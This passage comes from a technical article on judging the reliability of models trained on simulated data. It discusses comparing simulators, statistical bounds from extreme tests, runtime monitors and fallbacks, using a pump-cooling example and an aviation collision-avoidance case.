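4. If the original recording is further away than nearly all the simulated ones, treat the estimate as unreliable.

The method then improves the estimate, simulates new data around it and retrains the network's last layers. However, the test recordings came from the simulator itself. A real recording could fail the check even under ordinary conditions because of the simulation-to-measurement gap. The check also needs a recording from the condition of interest, so it could warn operators during the pump's first cooling failure but couldn't validate the range beforehand.

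### Comparing simulators

A second simulator with different equations can reveal errors that varying the first simulator's parameters would not. Even without measurements, the larger of the two simulators' errors must be at least half the difference between their predictions. For example, if they differ by 8 units at 120 °C, at least one is wrong by 4 units or more.

Agreement between simulators doesn't set an upper limit on their error, because simulators often share simplifications. Both versions of the code in the Omega fusion study treated the capsule as a perfect sphere, so close agreement between them would have been no evidence about uneven compression. Similarly, using ten pump simulators that all omit boiling is little better than using one.

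The comparison is more useful if the simulators differ in the physics that worries engineers. For example, engineers could run the pump simulator at 110 °C with and without a model of boiling. If boiling changes the predicted vibration by 0.1 mm/s, leaving it out probably matters little, but if the change is 10 mm/s, they know to measure the effect of boiling next. The comparison still depends on the boiling model being roughly right and on engineers having thought of boiling.

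### Measuring closer to the hole

Even one well-placed measurement can be valuable. In the example with three continuations, the line gives 4 at 80 °C and the curve gives 5.5, so a reading of 4.75 ± 1 would fit both. At 100 °C the predictions are 2, 5 and 9, and any reading accurate to within 1 unit would rule out at least two of them. A reading at 100 °C would not, however, detect a process that begins just above that temperature.

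Ordinary operation rarely provides such measurements. *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem using decisions such as how much stock to order. If a shop orders its usual amount and sells out, it learns that customers wanted at least that much, but not whether a larger order would have sold. Updating the simulator with more sales data from orders of the same size doesn't answer that question.

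The researchers compare four strategies:

- keep the original simulator;
- update it with data from current operation;
- try other actions on all units, for as long as the system runs;
- try other actions at random on a sample of units, for a fixed period.

They prove that the first two can miss a change that affects only untried actions. If the change continues steadily, the loss in each period grows with time, so the total loss grows with the square of the time. They also prove that checking for such a change loses value with every trial of an untried action if nothing has changed and that action is worse.

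Limited experiments are preferable to continual exploration when a bad action is expensive and the system may not have changed. In a simulation of vending machines where stocking mistakes were expensive, experiments did best in most cases once a change in demand had reached many machines. When a hidden change affected only a few machines, updating the simulator from current operation did best. When mistakes were cheap, no strategy beat the original simulator by more than a few per cent.

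The pump's operators face a similar choice, since they learn nothing about 100 °C by running at 60 °C or below. They could test one pump on a rig instead of heating every pump in the plant. But Parikh and colleagues limit the losses from experiments by using the simulator to calculate the expected loss. If the simulator leaves out boiling, this check could allow an experiment that destroys the pump. For hazardous systems, engineers need a separate reason to believe that an experiment is safe, and they should raise the temperature in small steps.

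### What a few extreme tests can prove

The example with three continuations shows that a withheld-extreme test may settle little. Suppose engineers fit the three kinds of discrepancy to the values at 20 and 40 °C, then predict the value at 60 °C, which is between 2 and 4. The best constant predicts 1.5 and fails. The line predicts 3 and the curve about 3.3, so both pass, although they lead to different conclusions about whether the pump is safe at 120 °C.

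The test is still worth doing because it eliminated one candidate. But like the forward test at Omega, it went only slightly beyond the other measurements.

The number of tests matters as well as their distance from the training data. If a model fails in a share p of extreme events, the chance that it passes n independent tests is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

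95% upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model passes all ten tests, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 26%. A model that fails in about one extreme event in four would still have a 5% chance of passing all ten.

| Tests passed, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If there are no failures in n tests, the bound is roughly 3/n for large n, so engineers need about 300 tests to get it down to 1%. One failure in ten tests raises the bound to 39%, and reaching 1% with one failure takes about 470 tests.

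Waiting for natural events is impractical. If a pump's cooling fails once every five years, one pump would take 1,500 years to produce 300 failures. A fleet of 300 such pumps would produce them in about five years, but only if operators recorded each pump's true condition and were willing to rely on other protection until then.

The tests must also be independent and resemble the events in which people will use the model. Ten heating tests on one pump share the same bearing, seal and sensors, so they may provide little more evidence than one test. Ten successes at 100 °C don't bound the failure rate at 120 °C. Engineers can easily run 300 tests in a simulator, but these bound the failure rate only in the simulator. Coverage counts don't give a failure rate.

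A high bound doesn't necessarily mean a high overall risk, because extreme events are rare. With 0.2 cooling failures a year and a failure rate of 26%, the monitor would miss

0.2 × 0.26 = 0.052

cooling emergencies a year, or one every 19 years. With a failure rate of 1%, it would miss one every 500 years. Whether either figure is acceptable depends on what happens when the monitor misses one.

### Runtime monitors and fallbacks

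Engineers can also limit the harm from a wrong prediction with a runtime monitor, a program that runs alongside the model and checks whether there is reason to trust it in current conditions. If there isn't, a fallback takes over, such as an automatic shutdown, a simpler controller or a person.

Many runtime monitors check for unfamiliar inputs. A simple one might measure the distance from the current reading to the nearest training example and raise a flag if that distance exceeds a threshold. For the pump, suppose temperature is the only input, the threshold is 5 degrees, and the measured training data range from 20 to 60 °C. A reading of 110 °C is 50 degrees from the nearest example, so the fallback takes over.

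Adding simulated data can suppress this warning. If the engineers add simulated readings for every degree from 20 to 130 °C, the same reading matches one of them exactly and the runtime monitor gives no warning, even though nobody has checked the model's predictions for that condition against a real pump.

More complex runtime monitors can have the same weakness. Some compare the predictions of several networks and flag cases where they differ. Networks trained only on measured data may differ widely at 110 °C, but after training on the same simulated data they may all reproduce the same mistake. Domain adaptation could worsen the problem, because it deliberately removes differences between simulated and measured features that a monitor might use. This argument is based on how the methods work, and experiments would have to show how often the problem occurs.

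A better design keeps a record of where each training example came from:

| Nearest training data | What the system could do |
|---|---|
| Measured | Use the prediction normally |
| Simulated only | Warn the operator, and use the prediction only with a wider safety margin or together with another safeguard |
| None | Switch to the fallback |

The middle row is a compromise, because if the runtime monitor rejected every condition without measured data, the fault-diagnosis model would be unavailable in the emergencies that engineers had simulated it for. The example with three continuations also shows how hard it is to choose a wider margin.

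Another approach, suggested by the check by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, is to test whether the simulator can reproduce the current reading. If boiling produced a vibration pattern unlike anything in the simulated data, this check could flag it even at a temperature the engineers had simulated. It would miss errors that don't affect the sensor readings, such as the wrong conductivity in the battery simulator.

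Aviation researchers have developed a fallback with a much stronger guarantee. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) use neural networks to compress large tables of collision-avoidance advice, because the full tables don't fit in current aircraft computers. They compare the network's advice with the original table at every grid point. Wherever the two differ, they store the original advice in a smaller table. In flight, the system checks the smaller table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry.

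In the best designs, the network gives the right answer for at least 97% of the grid points and the smaller table corrects the rest, so together they match the original table at every grid point. For the horizontal system, the network and smaller table take up almost a thousand times less space than the original table.

The guarantee requires knowing the right answer for every grid point. In a coverage hole, engineers don't know these answers, so they can't list the network's mistakes. They could build a table from simulated answers, but the system would then reproduce the simulator's errors exactly. The guarantee also applies only at the grid points, and real encounters can fall between them.

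A safer fallback for the pump would be one that doesn't depend on predicting vibration at 110 °C, such as a temperature switch that stops the pump whenever the liquid goes above 70 °C. If the liquid warms by 2 °C a minute after the cooling fails, the switch would act 25 minutes before the liquid reached 120 °C. An aircraft close to the ground, however, can't simply stop, so a runway detector needs a fallback that can complete or abandon the landing safely, such as a pilot or a separate navigation system.

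The fallback needs testing too, since heat could damage the switch or the wiring that stops the motor. But engineers can heat switches to 120 °C in an oven without destroying a pump each time, so 300 tests are feasible.
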